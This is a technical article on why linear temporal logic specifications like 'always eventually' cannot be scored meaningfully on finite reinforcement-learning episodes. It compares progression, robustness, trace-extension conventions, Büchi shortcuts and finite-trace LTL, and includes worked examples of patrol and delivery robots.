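# Scoring always-eventually specifications on finite episodes in reinforcement learning

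## Infinite specifications and episodic learning

In reinforcement learning, a computer program learns to act through trial and error. It tries actions in an environment, collects numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes designing those rewards as tedious and error-prone, and proposes stating the task in a formal logic and learning from that instead. A common choice is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli brought into computer science in 1977 as a way to reason about programs.

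LTL can express tasks that never finish, such as a patrol robot having to return to its checkpoint infinitely often. Whether the robot does so depends on its behaviour over an infinite run, but a learning algorithm has only finite episodes to learn from.

### Traces and formulas

LTL formulas are built from atomic propositions, which are statements that are true or false at each time step. For a robot, *a* could be "the robot is at the charger" and *b* "the robot is at the checkpoint". If the charger and the checkpoint are in different rooms, the set of true propositions at each time step is {a}, {b} or, when the robot is at neither, the empty set ∅. The infinite sequence of these sets is the trace of the robot's behaviour.

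Formulas combine propositions with the ordinary connectives (¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or") and with operators about time. The basic ones are X ("next") and U ("until"), where φ U ψ means that ψ holds now or later and φ holds at every step before that. From "until" come the two operators that matter most for never-ending tasks. F φ, "eventually φ", abbreviates true U φ, and G φ, "always φ", abbreviates ¬F¬φ. On a trace w₀w₁w₂… they work out as follows:

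- F a is true if a is in wₖ for some k.
- G a is true if a is in wₖ for every k.
- GF a is true if for every position i there is a k ≥ i with a in wₖ.
- FG a is true if there is a position i such that a is in wₖ for every k ≥ i.

The order of nesting changes the meaning. GF a, always-eventually, means that after every step the robot will visit the charger again, so it visits infinitely many times. FG a, eventually-always, means that from some step on the robot stays at the charger forever.

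The patrol task GF a ∧ GF b requires the robot to visit both the charger (a) and the checkpoint (b) infinitely often. The trace that repeats {a}, ∅, {b}, ∅ forever satisfies it. So does a trace whose rounds take ten steps, then a hundred, then a thousand, and so on, because the formula puts no limit on the gaps between visits. A robot that patrols perfectly for a million steps and then parks on the charger forever violates the formula because it stops visiting the checkpoint. It still satisfies GF a, and even FG a.

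### Safety, liveness and the four classes

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, based the standard division of properties on what a finite piece of a trace can reveal about them. A property is a safety property if every infinite trace that violates it has a finite prefix whose infinite continuations all violate it too. An example is "The robot never enters the stairwell." A property is a liveness property if every finite prefix has at least one infinite continuation that satisfies it.

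The patrol task is a liveness property because any finite history, even one in which the robot has sat in a corridor for a year, can be extended to satisfy GF a ∧ GF b by appending the loop {a}, ∅, {b}, ∅ forever. Alpern and Schneider point out that the "good thing" required by a liveness property need not be a single event. In their example, starvation freedom, a process must make progress infinitely often, so the good thing is an infinite collection of events. A violation of a safety property, by contrast, happens at an identifiable point. Many practical specifications combine safety and liveness, as when the patrol robot must also keep out of the stairwell, and Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

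Liveness, however, includes both "reach the charger once" and "reach the charger infinitely often", which pose very different problems for a learner. *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties* (Manna and Pnueli, 1990) gives a finer classification. It starts with a test on finite sequences, such as "the last step is at the charger", and classifies properties by how many prefixes of an infinite trace must pass it.

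| Class | Prefixes that must pass the test | Simplest formula | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | all | G a | two processes never occupy their critical sections together |
| Guarantee | at least one | F a | a program terminates |
| Recurrence | infinitely many | GF a | every request gets a response |
| Persistence | all but finitely many | FG a | a system settles into a stable condition and stays there |

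The response example is a recurrence property, although its formula, G(request → F response), may not look like one. The formula holds exactly when, at infinitely many time steps, no request is pending.

Recurrence and persistence are dual, since a trace violates GF a exactly when it satisfies FG ¬a. Each class strictly contains all the safety and guarantee properties. Manna and Pnueli argue that GF b is not a safety property because any finite sequence can begin a trace that satisfies it. A safety test would have to pass every finite sequence, so it would pass every trace, including those with no b.

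They also showed that two recurrence properties joined by "and" make another recurrence property, which is less obvious. For the patrol robot, a prefix passes the combined test when the robot has just reached the checkpoint for the first time since its last visit to the charger. Infinitely many prefixes pass if and only if the robot visits both places infinitely often, so one count of completed rounds can replace two separate counts.

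### Why designers chose infinite traces

Manna and Pnueli had reactive systems in mind, such as operating systems or programs that control industrial plants. These systems exist to keep interacting with their surroundings and have no final result to check. Lamport, in *Liveness*, concedes that nothing runs for ever and calls the infinite behaviour a "convenient abstraction", comparable to the infinite set of integers, which nobody could write out in full. With this abstraction, the designer doesn't have to model an end of time. Runs that stop still fit, because Alpern and Schneider, like Manna and Pnueli, make them infinite by repeating the final state.

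It also spares the designer from choosing a deadline. With a specification such as "return to the charger within k steps", the designer must pick k, and pick it again whenever the model changes. If engineers halve the duration of a simulation step, k has to double, while GF a stays the same. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Horn (2009), in *Finitary Winning in ω-Regular Games*, count this independence from step size as one main strength of classical liveness. The other is simplicity. A component's response time may depend on the request in complicated ways, and "eventually" lets the specification leave those details out.

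Lamport adds that a deadline changes the type of property. "The program terminates within a billion years" is a safety property, because the first billion years of a run are enough to refute it. Termination without a deadline can't be refuted at any particular time, but he thinks it is still worth checking, because an algorithm that never terminates will not terminate within a billion years either.

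The drawback is that a controller can satisfy an LTL specification while behaving in a way nobody wants. Chatterjee and colleagues give the example of an elevator controller whose response time grows from request to request without bound. Every passenger eventually gets an elevator, so the controller meets its specification, but it is useless. Kupferman, Piterman and Vardi, in *From Liveness to Promptness*, observe that designers tend to read "eventually" as meaning within some bound they have not worked out. If they are right, many people who write GF a want a stronger guarantee than it provides.

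### Büchi automata

To use a formula, a learning algorithm needs a device that reads the trace step by step and tracks progress, such as a Büchi automaton. The automaton has finitely many states, some of which are accepting, and moves between them as it reads. It accepts an infinite trace if some run on that trace visits an accepting state infinitely often.

The automaton for GF a has two states, the initial state q₀ and the accepting state q₁. From either state, an input that contains a leads to q₁ and any other input leads to q₀, so the automaton is in q₁ exactly when the robot has just been at the charger. On the trace that repeats {a}, ∅, ∅ forever, the run is q₀, q₁, q₀, q₀, q₁, q₀, q₀ and so on. It makes an accepting visit every third step, and the automaton accepts. On the trace {a}, ∅, {a}, ∅, {a} followed by ∅ forever, the run makes three accepting visits and then stays in q₀, so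 the automaton rejects, just as it would if there had been no visits. Almagor, Hirshfeld and Kupferman (2010) note in *Promptness in ω-regular automata* that acceptance puts no bound on the number of transitions between one visit and the next.

The full patrol task takes three states. In q₀ the robot still needs the charger, and {a} leads to q₁. In q₁ it needs the checkpoint, and {b} leads to the accepting state q₂. All other inputs in q₀ and q₁ leave the state unchanged. From q₂, {a} leads to q₁ and anything else leads to q₀. Each visit to q₂ marks one completed round, so counting these visits is another form of Manna and Pnueli's combined count.

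Both of these automata are deterministic, meaning the current state and the input determine the next state. No deterministic Büchi automaton exists for FG a. A Büchi automaton for that formula must choose a moment to commit to "a holds from here on". This does no harm when the whole trace is known, because acceptance only requires that *some* run succeeds, and one can look ahead to find it. In a random environment, looking ahead is impossible. Suppose an automaton must enter a "heads" branch or a "tails" branch just before a coin toss. It accepts every trace, since one of the two runs always fits, but a controller that has to choose a branch before the coin lands will be wrong half the time.

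One remedy is to convert the automaton into a fully deterministic one with a richer acceptance condition. *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (Weinhuber, Prokop and colleagues, 2026) calls this conversion notoriously difficult in theory and in practice. Researchers in reinforcement learning often use a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton (LDBA) instead, which is only partly deterministic. *DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024), which presents a method for training one agent to follow many LTL instructions, defines an LDBA as an automaton in two parts, with all accepting states in the second. Within each part, the current state and input determine the next state. The only choices are jumps from the first part to the second, which consume no input.

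Their example is (FG a) ∨ F b. From the initial state, reading b moves the automaton to an accepting state that it never leaves. The automaton can instead jump to another accepting state, from which it accepts only if a holds at every step from then on. The controller can delay that jump until the robot is on the charger and able to stay there, so it needs no foresight. This freedom to wait comes from the standard translation of LTL into LDBAs. The two-part structure alone does not guarantee it, since one could build the coin guess into a jump.

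### Learning by episodes

The usual model of the environment in reinforcement learning is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability distribution over initial states, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. The learner does not know the transition function. A policy is a rule that assigns to each state a probability distribution over actions. A reward function gives a number rₜ at each step t, and the standard aim is to maximise the expected discounted return

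J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where π is the policy and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Discounting keeps an infinite sum finite: a reward of 1 at every step for ever comes to 1/(1 − γ), or 100 when γ is 0.99. It also makes late rewards nearly worthless. With the same γ, a reward of 1 that arrives after 500 steps adds about 0.007. The date of a visit therefore matters a great deal to the return and not at all to the truth of GF a.

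Jothimurugan and colleagues describe the learner's access to the environment as two operations. *Step* takes an action and returns a next state, drawn at random according to the transition function. *Reset* puts the environment back into a fresh initial state. An episode is the run between one reset and the next, such as 500 steps of patrol, and training consists of many episodes. Resets are useful because a robot stuck behind a door learns nothing more until somebody moves it. It matters whether an episode ends because the task is over or because a time limit has run out.

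A policy that sees only the robot's position cannot carry out the patrol, because in the corridor it needs to know which room comes next. The product MDP supplies this memory by pairing each environment state s with an automaton state q. When the robot acts, s changes according to the environment's probabilities and q changes according to the label of s, the set of propositions true there. A jump in an LDBA becomes an extra action that changes q but not s. Jackermeier and Abate never construct the full product, but update q during the episode.

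In the product, a run satisfies the specification if it visits accepting automaton states infinitely often. A policy's satisfaction probability is the probability that this happens, and a learner with an LTL task should maximise it. This measure can heavily penalise small risks that recur. Suppose a policy takes a short cut on every round, and each time the robot has a 1 in 100 chance of getting permanently stuck. The robot will eventually get stuck, so the policy's satisfaction probability is 0. A policy that takes the same risk only once, at the start, and then patrols safely forever has a satisfaction probability of 0.99.

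*The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) distinguishes the infinite behaviour of a running program from a monitor's finite observation of it. The same distinction applies to the patrol robot. The truth of GF a ∧ GF b, and therefore the satisfaction probability, depends on the entire infinite trace. An episode gives the learner only a finite prefix, and every finite prefix can be continued into an infinite trace that satisfies the formula or into one that violates it.

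## What goes wrong when always-eventually is scored on a finite episode

The obvious way to train a robot on GF a is to check each episode against the formula and reward those that pass. There are several rules for this check, but when applied to GF a, some give every episode the same result, and the rest give a result that depends only on the last step.

### No prefix settles the formula

Any finite prefix of the robot's trace can continue into a trace that satisfies GF a or one that violates it, so no finite episode can prove or refute the formula.

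People who monitor running software have the same difficulty. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *The good, the bad, and the ugly, but how ugly is ugly?*, recall a three-valued logic that they had proposed for this purpose, now known as LTL₃. On a finite prefix, a formula is

- true if every infinite continuation satisfies it,
- false if every infinite continuation violates it,
- unknown otherwise.

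F a becomes true at the first visit to the charger, and G a becomes false at the first step away from it, but GF a stays unknown forever. Amjad and colleagues make the same argument about "every request gets a response" and conclude that no run-time monitor will ever be useful for it.

Another of their examples shows that the problem comes from an infinite conjunction. Let Pᵢ be the property "the robot is at the charger on at least i steps". Whatever has happened so far, the robot can still make Pᵢ definitely true by visiting the charger i more times. GF a is the conjunction of P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on without end, and it can never receive a definite verdict. A million visits establish the first million properties but leave infinitely many open.

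Bauer and colleagues make the more general claim that finite observation can never settle a liveness property unless it is also a guarantee property. This is right for GF a and for the patrol task GF a ∧ GF b, but a little too strong in general. The formula GF a ∨ X b, which Amjad and colleagues use for another purpose, is a liveness property and not a guarantee property, yet it is certainly true once b holds at the second step.

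### A reward that never arrives

"Unknown" is an accurate verdict, but a learner can do nothing with it. The effect is easy to see in LTL2Action, a method for training one agent to follow many different LTL instructions, which Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues (2021), in *LTL2Action*, built on a technique called formula progression. After each step, the program rewrites the formula into whatever remains to be satisfied. If σ is the set of propositions true at that step, the rules are:

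- A proposition p becomes true if p is in σ, and false if it is not.
- For ¬φ and φ ∧ ψ, the program rewrites the parts and keeps the connective.
- X φ becomes φ.
- φ U ψ becomes prog(σ, ψ) ∨ (prog(σ, φ) ∧ φ U ψ), where prog(σ, φ) is the rewritten form of φ.

The agent gets a reward of 1 when the formula becomes "true" and −1 when it becomes "false", and either outcome ends the episode. The reward is 0 at all other steps. This works well for the instruction "go to a red square and then to a green one", written F(red ∧ F green). The formula shrinks to F green when the agent reaches a red square, then becomes "true" when the agent reaches a green one and earns the reward of 1.

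The rules for F and G follow from the rule for U. F a becomes "true" if a holds now and otherwise remains F a. G φ becomes prog(σ, φ) ∧ G φ, so a G never goes away unless something falsifies it. Applied to GF a, they give:

- at the charger, true ∧ GF a, which is just GF a;
- away from the charger, F a ∧ GF a, which is equivalent to GF a, because a robot that will visit infinitely often will certainly visit once.

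The formula never shrinks. A perfect patrol earns 0 at every step, and so does a robot that never moves.

Vaezipoor and colleagues acknowledge that the agent in LTL2Action receives "no meaningful reward signal" for formulas of the form GF a. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues, 2026) also lists the lack of support for infinite-horizon tasks as a drawback of the method. Better simplification of the formulas would not help. Amjad and colleagues proved that progression reaches a trivially true formula exactly when the LTL₃ verdict is "true", and a trivially false formula exactly when the verdict is "false". The reward in LTL2Action is therefore the LTL₃ verdict written as a number, with 0 for "unknown".

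*Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (2026) concludes that the method works only for guarantee properties, and that rewards for general LTL need additional information that plain progression does not supply. Safety formulas produce some signal because violating one gives a reward of −1, but this can make matters worse when a task combines a safety requirement with an always-eventually one. Suppose the robot must keep returning to the charger and also stay out of the stairwell. Entering the stairwell gives −1 and nothing gives +1, so the best possible return is 0. A robot that stands still for the whole episode gets the same return as one that patrols perfectly, while a learner that explores the building risks the penalty.

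Vaezipoor and colleagues suggest working around this by giving a suitable reward after a very large number of steps, such as a million. But a million steps are still a finite prefix, and someone has to decide how to score it.

### Judging an unfinished path

*Reasoning with Temporal Logic on Truncated Paths*, by Eisner, Fisman and colleagues, defines three ways to judge a path that may have stopped too early. The paper was written with hardware design in mind, where simulations stop at arbitrary points and resets cut computations short. When the outcome is in doubt, the weak view returns "true" and the strong view returns "false". The neutral view applies the traditional finite-path definitions, in which "always" means at every step of the path and "eventually" means at some step.

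Each view is useful in testing. An engineer monitoring a test of arbitrary length would choose the weak view, so that a request still waiting at the end does not count against the design, while one writing a test to run until the correct output appears would choose the strong view. All three views behave reasonably on simple formulas. For example, if the path ends before the robot reaches the charger, F a holds under the weak view but not under the strong or neutral view.

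Eisner and colleagues observe that on a finite path, F φ holds weakly for every formula φ, and G φ holds strongly for none. Every episode therefore passes GF a under the weak view, because F a holds weakly from every position, and fails it under the strong view, because the formula begins with G. A learner rewarded according to either verdict gets the same reward whatever it does.

Under the weak view, every episode also satisfies FG ¬a, the negation of GF a, because that formula begins with F. An episode spent entirely in the corridor therefore satisfies both GF a, which says the robot will keep returning to the charger forever, and FG ¬a, which says it will eventually stop returning.

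### The collapse to the last step

Episodes can receive different scores only under the neutral view. This view amounts to treating the finite trace as complete, an interpretation of LTL that De Giacomo and Vardi call LTLf in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*.

On a finite trace w₀w₁…wₙ, GF a is true exactly when a holds at the last step, that is, when a is in wₙ. The formula requires that for every position i there is a position k, with i ≤ k ≤ n, such that a is in wₖ. When i = n, the only possible k is n, so a must be in wₙ. Conversely, if a is in wₙ, then k = n works for every i.

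FG a requires a position i such that a is in wₖ for every k from i to n. That range always includes n, so a must hold at the last step. Conversely, if a holds at the last step, we can take i = n. So FG a is also true exactly when a is in wₙ.

On infinite traces, "always eventually" and "eventually always" express different classes of property, recurrence and persistence, but on finite traces they are equivalent, and both only require the condition to hold at the last step. De Giacomo and Vardi conclude that no direct nesting of "always" and "eventually" is meaningful in LTLf, although some formulas that combine the two through other connectives remain meaningful on finite traces.

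In a 500-step episode, a robot that has made fifty trips to the charger fails if it is in the corridor at step 500, while a robot that has idled in the corridor for 499 steps passes if it reaches the charger at step 500. Amjad and colleagues use the example of a light that alternates between on and off. The verdict on "the light is on infinitely often" flips at every step, so the same behaviour gets opposite scores in episodes of 499 and 500 steps.

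Amjad and colleagues direct this example at a four-valued logic that refines LTL₃. Bauer and colleagues proposed replacing "unknown" with "possibly true" and "possibly false", so that a monitor can give a more informative verdict while the question is open. These labels are suitably cautious, but in the version that Amjad and colleagues examine, the neutral verdict determines which label applies, and for GF a the last step determines the neutral verdict.

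Averaging over many episodes does not fix this problem. A policy's average score is the probability that the robot is at the charger when the episode ends. If the episode ends at a random point in the robot's round, a robot that visits the charger every second step averages 0.5 and one that visits every tenth step averages 0.1, even though both satisfy GF a with certainty. Longer episodes do not change these averages.

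### The same collapse in numbers

A yes-or-no verdict at the end of an episode gives the agent little information to learn from, so designers often replace it with robustness, a real number that is positive when the trace satisfies the formula and increases with the margin by which it does so. One might hope that a graded score would credit the earlier visits.

*Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Kapoor, Balakrishnan and Deshmukh, 2020) gives the usual rules for computing robustness. The robustness of a condition f(s) ≥ c at a given step is f(s) − c. "And" takes the minimum of its parts and "not" reverses the sign. G takes the lowest value from the current step on, and F takes the highest. *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (2016), which proposes a logic of this kind for finite trajectories, gives the example of the two-step trajectory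 (11, 5). The condition s < 10 has robustness −1 at the first step and 5 at the second, so F(s < 10) has robustness 5.

Let mₜ be the robot's margin to the charger at step t, positive when the robot is on the charging pad and negative when it is off. The robustness of GF a is then

min over t of (max over t′ ≥ t of mₜ′).

The inner maximum runs over the steps from t to the end. As t increases, steps drop out and none are added, so the maximum can only fall or stay level. It is lowest at t = n, where only mₙ remains, so the whole expression equals mₙ, the last margin. For FG a, the minimum and maximum swap. The inner minimum can only rise or stay level as t increases, so the outer maximum is again mₙ.

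Here are two episodes of six steps. One robot keeps returning to the charger, and the other arrives late.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returning robot: margin | 2 | −1 | 3 | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| Returning robot: highest margin from here on | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Late robot: margin | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 | 1 |
| Late robot: highest margin from here on | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

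Each robot's score is the lowest entry in its "highest margin" row. The returning robot has made three visits and scores −1, a violation. The late robot has made one visit and scores +1. If the returning robot carries on alternating, it satisfies GF a, and if the late robot leaves the charger and never comes back, it violates GF a, so the score can rank the two in the wrong order. A rule that required a visit in every window of two steps would rank the returning robot higher. Larger margins on the earlier visits would not help. If the returning robot's margin at step 4 were 100 instead of 1, its score would still be −1.

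This score rewards the learner only for being as far inside the charging area as possible when the episode ends. If the robot can't observe the time, a good strategy is to drive to the charger and stay there. Staying there satisfies GF a, so a bad score may still produce an acceptable policy when the task involves a single place where the robot can park.

The problem is different when the robot cannot prolong the event. Suppose a means "the robot hands over a parcel", which takes one step and then requires a trip to fetch another parcel. A learner that can observe the time does best by holding one parcel for the entire episode and handing it over at the last step. Its training gives it no reason to deliver a second one.

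Planning methods can also put off reaching the goal forever. At each step, the controller of Kapoor and colleagues uses a learned model to predict the next H steps, searches for the action sequence with the highest robustness, carries out only the first action, and plans again. If the formula were GF a, the controller would be maximising the margin H steps from now. Suppose H is 10 and the charger is three steps away. Waiting seven steps and then going scores as well as going now and staying. If the robot waits one step and replans, it faces the same tie and may wait again.

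A plain F leaves a similar tie once the goal is within reach, but in the experiments of Kapoor and colleagues the planner still drove a car to the top of a hill under the formula F(x > 0.4). Robustness over a finite horizon makes good sense for that task and for balancing a pole, which they specified with a plain G. The score of a plain F or G depends on the whole predicted path, whereas nesting them makes the score depend on the last step alone.

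### Two places to visit

The collapse is worse for the patrol task GF a ∧ GF b. On a finite trace, GF a requires the robot to be at the charger at the last step, and GF b requires it to be at the checkpoint at the same step. The charger and checkpoint are in different rooms, so no finite trace satisfies the specification. A learner given a reward of 1 only for satisfaction therefore gets 0 in every episode and cannot use the reward to distinguish good policies from bad ones.

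Robustness does vary from episode to episode here, but it favours the wrong behaviour. Since "and" takes the minimum, the score is the smaller of the two margins at the last step. Suppose the charger and the checkpoint are 10 metres apart and the robot has reached a place when it is within 1 metre of it, so that each margin is 1 minus the distance in metres. At either place, one margin is 1 and the other is −9, so the score is −9. Halfway between them, both margins are −4, which gives the best available score of −4. The learner would therefore train the robot to finish each episode at the midpoint, where it has reached neither place.

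Rewriting the task without any directly nested operators doesn't avoid the problem. De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali, in *Reasoning on LTL on Finite Traces*, consider the formula

F a ∧ G(a → F b) ∧ G(b → F a) ∧ G(¬a ∨ ¬b).

The formula requires a to happen at some point, b to follow every a, a to follow every b, and the two never to coincide. On infinite traces, this is the patrol task with the charger and the checkpoint in separate rooms, and the robot can satisfy it by going back and forth. No finite trace can satisfy it. Since a must happen, a finite trace would have a last step at which either proposition holds. If a holds at that step, b must hold then or later. It can't hold then, because the final clause forbids a and b from coinciding, and it can't hold later, because neither proposition holds after that step. The same argument applies if b holds at the last step.

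### Inventing an infinite ending

Another approach keeps the infinite semantics and fills in the missing part of the trace by convention. Bauer and Haslum say in *LTL Goal Specifications Revisited* that the most common convention in planning is to repeat the last state forever. This fits the classical assumption that only the plan's actions change the world, so the world stays the same after the plan ends.

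For GF a, the result again depends only on where the robot ends. If it ends at the charger, a holds forever in the extended trace and the formula is satisfied. If it ends anywhere else, the formula is violated. Bauer and Haslum proved that for all formulas without the "next" operator, extending the trace this way gives the same result as evaluating them directly on the finite trace. They note that GF p ∧ GF ¬p can then never be true, since only a trace that keeps changing can satisfy it.

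The convention also makes some different formulas equivalent. "From some point on, the robot is always at the charger or the checkpoint" ordinarily allows the robot to move back and forth forever, if the two places are close enough. "From some point on it is always at the charger, or from some point on it is always at the checkpoint" requires it to eventually stay at one of them. When the last state repeats, the robot stays where the episode ended, so both formulas hold if that is the charger or the checkpoint, and neither holds otherwise.

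Another convention, from business process modelling, extends the finite trace with infinitely many steps in which a special proposition called "end" is true and every other proposition is false. De Giacomo and colleagues trace it to a 2006 proposal by van der Aalst and Pesic, who added an invisible final activity to each process so that software for infinite traces could handle finite ones. De Giacomo and colleagues call the idea appealing but incorrect in general. For example, GF a is false for every episode, including those that end at the charger, because a is false at every step after the episode ends.

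The table compares the verdicts on one short trace, {a}, {a}, in which the robot spends both of its steps at the charger.

| Formula | Finite trace read directly | Last state repeats | "End" repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| F a | true | true | true |
| G a | true | true | false |
| GF a | true | true | false |
| FG ¬a | false | false | true |

De Giacomo and colleagues suggest repeating the last state when propositions describe the state of the world, and using the "end" symbol when they stand for actions. The advice is reasonable, but it means that an episode's score can depend on how the modeller phrases a proposition. An episode that finishes with the robot at the charger passes if a is "the robot is at the charger" but fails if a is "the robot docks".

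They also give a translation that accounts for the "end" symbol and recovers the formula's finite-trace meaning. GF a becomes G(F(a ∧ ¬end) ∨ end), which requires that at every step before the end, the robot is at the charger or will visit it later in the episode. That is true exactly when the robot is at the charger at the last real step. So under the "end" convention, the score is either always zero or, after the translation, again depends only on the last real step.

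### Reading a Büchi automaton as a finite one

A finite episode cannot contain infinitely many accepting visits, so a designer who has already built a Büchi automaton for the task may take a shortcut and accept the episode if its run ends in an accepting state.

Gerevini and colleagues stated this rule in 2009 as if it were obviously correct, writing that for finite trajectories the Büchi condition reduces to the ordinary condition of ending in an accepting state. De Giacomo and colleagues quote this claim and point out that it is wrong if one simply keeps the accepting states of the Büchi automaton.

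For GF a, the short cut happens to give the same result as LTLf, because the two-state automaton is in its accepting state exactly when the robot has just been at the charger. De Giacomo and colleagues' counterexample is the formula with four clauses. No finite trace satisfies it, so a correct finite automaton for it accepts nothing. But the Büchi automaton for the same formula has reachable accepting states, and the short cut wrongly accepts every finite trace that ends in one.

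For example, on the trace {a}, {b}, the run of the three-state patrol automaton ends in the accepting state q₂, so the short cut reports success. Under LTLf the same trace fails, because the robot is not at both places in the last step. The short cut replaces the specification with a different one, roughly "the episode ends just as the robot completes a round".

That replacement might help a learner, because a reward of 1 for ending in q₂ separates some episodes from others, whereas a correct LTLf reward for the patrol is always 0. But the robot earns the same reward for one round as for a hundred, and if it finishes a hundred rounds and then takes one step into the corridor before the episode ends, the automaton returns to q₀ and the reward is 0.

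The reward also depends on details of the automaton that have nothing to do with the task. Another automaton for GF a ∧ GF b requires a visit to the checkpoint first and reaches its accepting state on the next arrival at the charger. It is equivalent to the original on infinite traces, since a robot that completes infinitely many rounds starting from the charger also completes infinitely many starting from the checkpoint. On finite traces, however, the episode {a}, {b} ends in an accepting state only in the original automaton, and {b}, {a} only in the alternative. Whether the robot receives the reward then depends on which automaton the translation software happened to produce.

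## Treating tasks as finite, with temporal logic on finite traces

People mostly train agents on tasks that end, such as delivering a parcel, playing a game or landing a spacecraft. For these tasks, the designer can avoid infinite traces by writing the specification in LTLf and treating each episode as a complete trace. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026) prefers LTLf to LTL because its episodes stop at a fixed horizon. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) deals with infinite traces, but also describes LTLf as a logic for episodic learning.

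Another advantage of LTLf is that a formula is either true or false by the last step of an episode, so the designer can give a reward of 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. A policy's expected reward then equals its satisfaction probability, which anyone can estimate by running the policy again. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives a bound under which the success rate over 1,000 new episodes is within 0.043 of the true probability, with 95% confidence, however complicated the environment is. All this assumes that the episode is the whole task.

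### The logic

LTLf has the same formulas as LTL. On a finite trace w₀w₁…wₙ, the connectives work as usual and the other rules are:

- a holds at step i if a is in wᵢ.
- X φ holds at step i if i < n and φ holds at step i + 1.
- φ U ψ holds at step i if ψ holds at some step j with i ≤ j ≤ n, and φ holds at every step from i up to but not including j.

F and G come from U as before, so "eventually" now means before the episode ends and "always" means until it ends.

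The condition i < n makes X a "strong" next, which is false at the last step because there is no next step. LTLf also has a "weak" next, N φ, which is true if φ holds at the next step or if there is no next step. The two are equivalent on infinite traces. Weinhuber and colleagues give two examples of what happens when a designer picks the wrong one for finite traces. No finite trace satisfies G X a, because X a is false at the last step, and every finite trace satisfies F N a, because N a is true at the last step.

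The weak next also lets a formula refer to the end of the episode. The formula N false, usually abbreviated *last*, holds only at the final step, so F(a ∧ last) means "the robot is at the charger when the episode ends". *First-order Temporal Logic on Finite Traces* (Artale, Mazzullo and Ozaki, 2022) uses such formulas to show how much finite and infinite traces differ. For example, "there is a last step" is true on every finite trace and on no infinite one.

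### From formula to reward

Suppose a delivery robot must answer every request (r) with a delivery (d) and never enter the stairwell (s). The formula is

G(r → F d) ∧ G ¬s.

De Giacomo and colleagues give an algorithm that turns such a formula directly into an automaton. As in LTL2Action's formula progression, each state records what remains to be satisfied, but the algorithm adds rules for the last step. If d does not hold, F d normally stays F d, but at the last step it becomes false. After a step outside the stairwell, G ¬s normally stays G ¬s, but at the last step it becomes true, because the robot has no steps left in which to violate it.

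In general the algorithm produces a nondeterministic automaton, which a standard procedure converts into a deterministic finite automaton (DFA). A DFA accepts a finite trace if its run ends in an accepting state. The delivery task needs three states:

- q₀, the initial and only accepting state, in which no request is waiting;
- q₁, in which a request is waiting, so F d is outstanding;
- q₂, which the automaton enters if the robot steps into the stairwell and then never leaves.

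A request without a delivery at the same step moves the automaton from q₀ to q₁, and a delivery moves it back. On the episode ∅, {r}, ∅, {d}, {r}, {d}, the automaton goes through q₀, q₁, q₁, q₀, q₁, q₀, and the robot receives a reward of 1 at the end. If the episode stopped one step earlier, the second request would still be unfulfilled and the reward would be 0.

The learner then works in the product of the environment and the automaton. Adalat and colleagues add the elapsed time to the state, because the best action can depend on how many steps remain. In the worst case, the DFA's size is doubly exponential in the size of the formula, but they note that practical objectives rarely nest operators deeply and that existing tools compile them in milliseconds.

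If every episode lasts H steps, the expected discounted return is γ^H times the satisfaction probability, so discounting does not change which policy is best. But if episodes stop on success, discounting can favour a faster route over a more reliable one. Suppose one route reaches the charger after 100 steps with probability 0.9 and another reaches it after 10 steps with probability 0.6. With γ = 0.99, the expected discounted return is about 0.33 for the first route and 0.54 for the second. Setting γ to 1 removes this bias, and the return stays finite because episodes are finite.

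The formula can also be too easy to satisfy. A robot that never receives a request satisfies G(r → F d) without delivering anything, and if it can avoid requests by staying out of range, the reward encourages it to. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* is about auditing trained policies for this kind of vacuous success.

### Current uses

A single reward at the end of an episode gives a learner little information. A robot that answers nine requests out of ten receives the same 0 as one that answers none. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) instead uses monitors that give a reward at every step. Propositions take values between 0 and 1, such as how upright a pole is, and the monitor keeps running minimums for "always" and running maximums for "eventually".

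Adalat and Belardinelli compared these graded monitors with true-or-false monitors and hand-written rewards in twelve standard environments, using a measure of task completion that the agent never saw in training. The largest gain came in Acrobot, a two-link pendulum that the agent must swing upwards. Average completion over training was 4.8% with the true-or-false monitor, 94.8% with the graded one and 99.1% with the hand-written reward. They conclude that graded monitors consistently match or beat true-or-false ones, but in Frozen Lake the true-or-false monitor averaged 62.2% and the graded one 59.0%. They acknowledge that the benefit depends on whether the designer can find a good numerical measure for the task.

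Rewarding every step also changes the objective. Even their true-or-false monitor gives a reward of 1 for each step spent in an accepting state. In the delivery task, a robot that ignores only the final request would then lose the reward for a few steps, whereas under the end-of-episode reward it would lose everything. Many designers would prefer the per-step reward, but its expected total is no longer the probability of satisfying the specification.

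Papers also sometimes describe formulas on finite traces by their infinite-trace meaning. For CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole, Adalat and Belardinelli specify FG(reach_goal) and call it a persistence property. On a finite trace, however, the formula only requires the cart to be at the goal at the last step.

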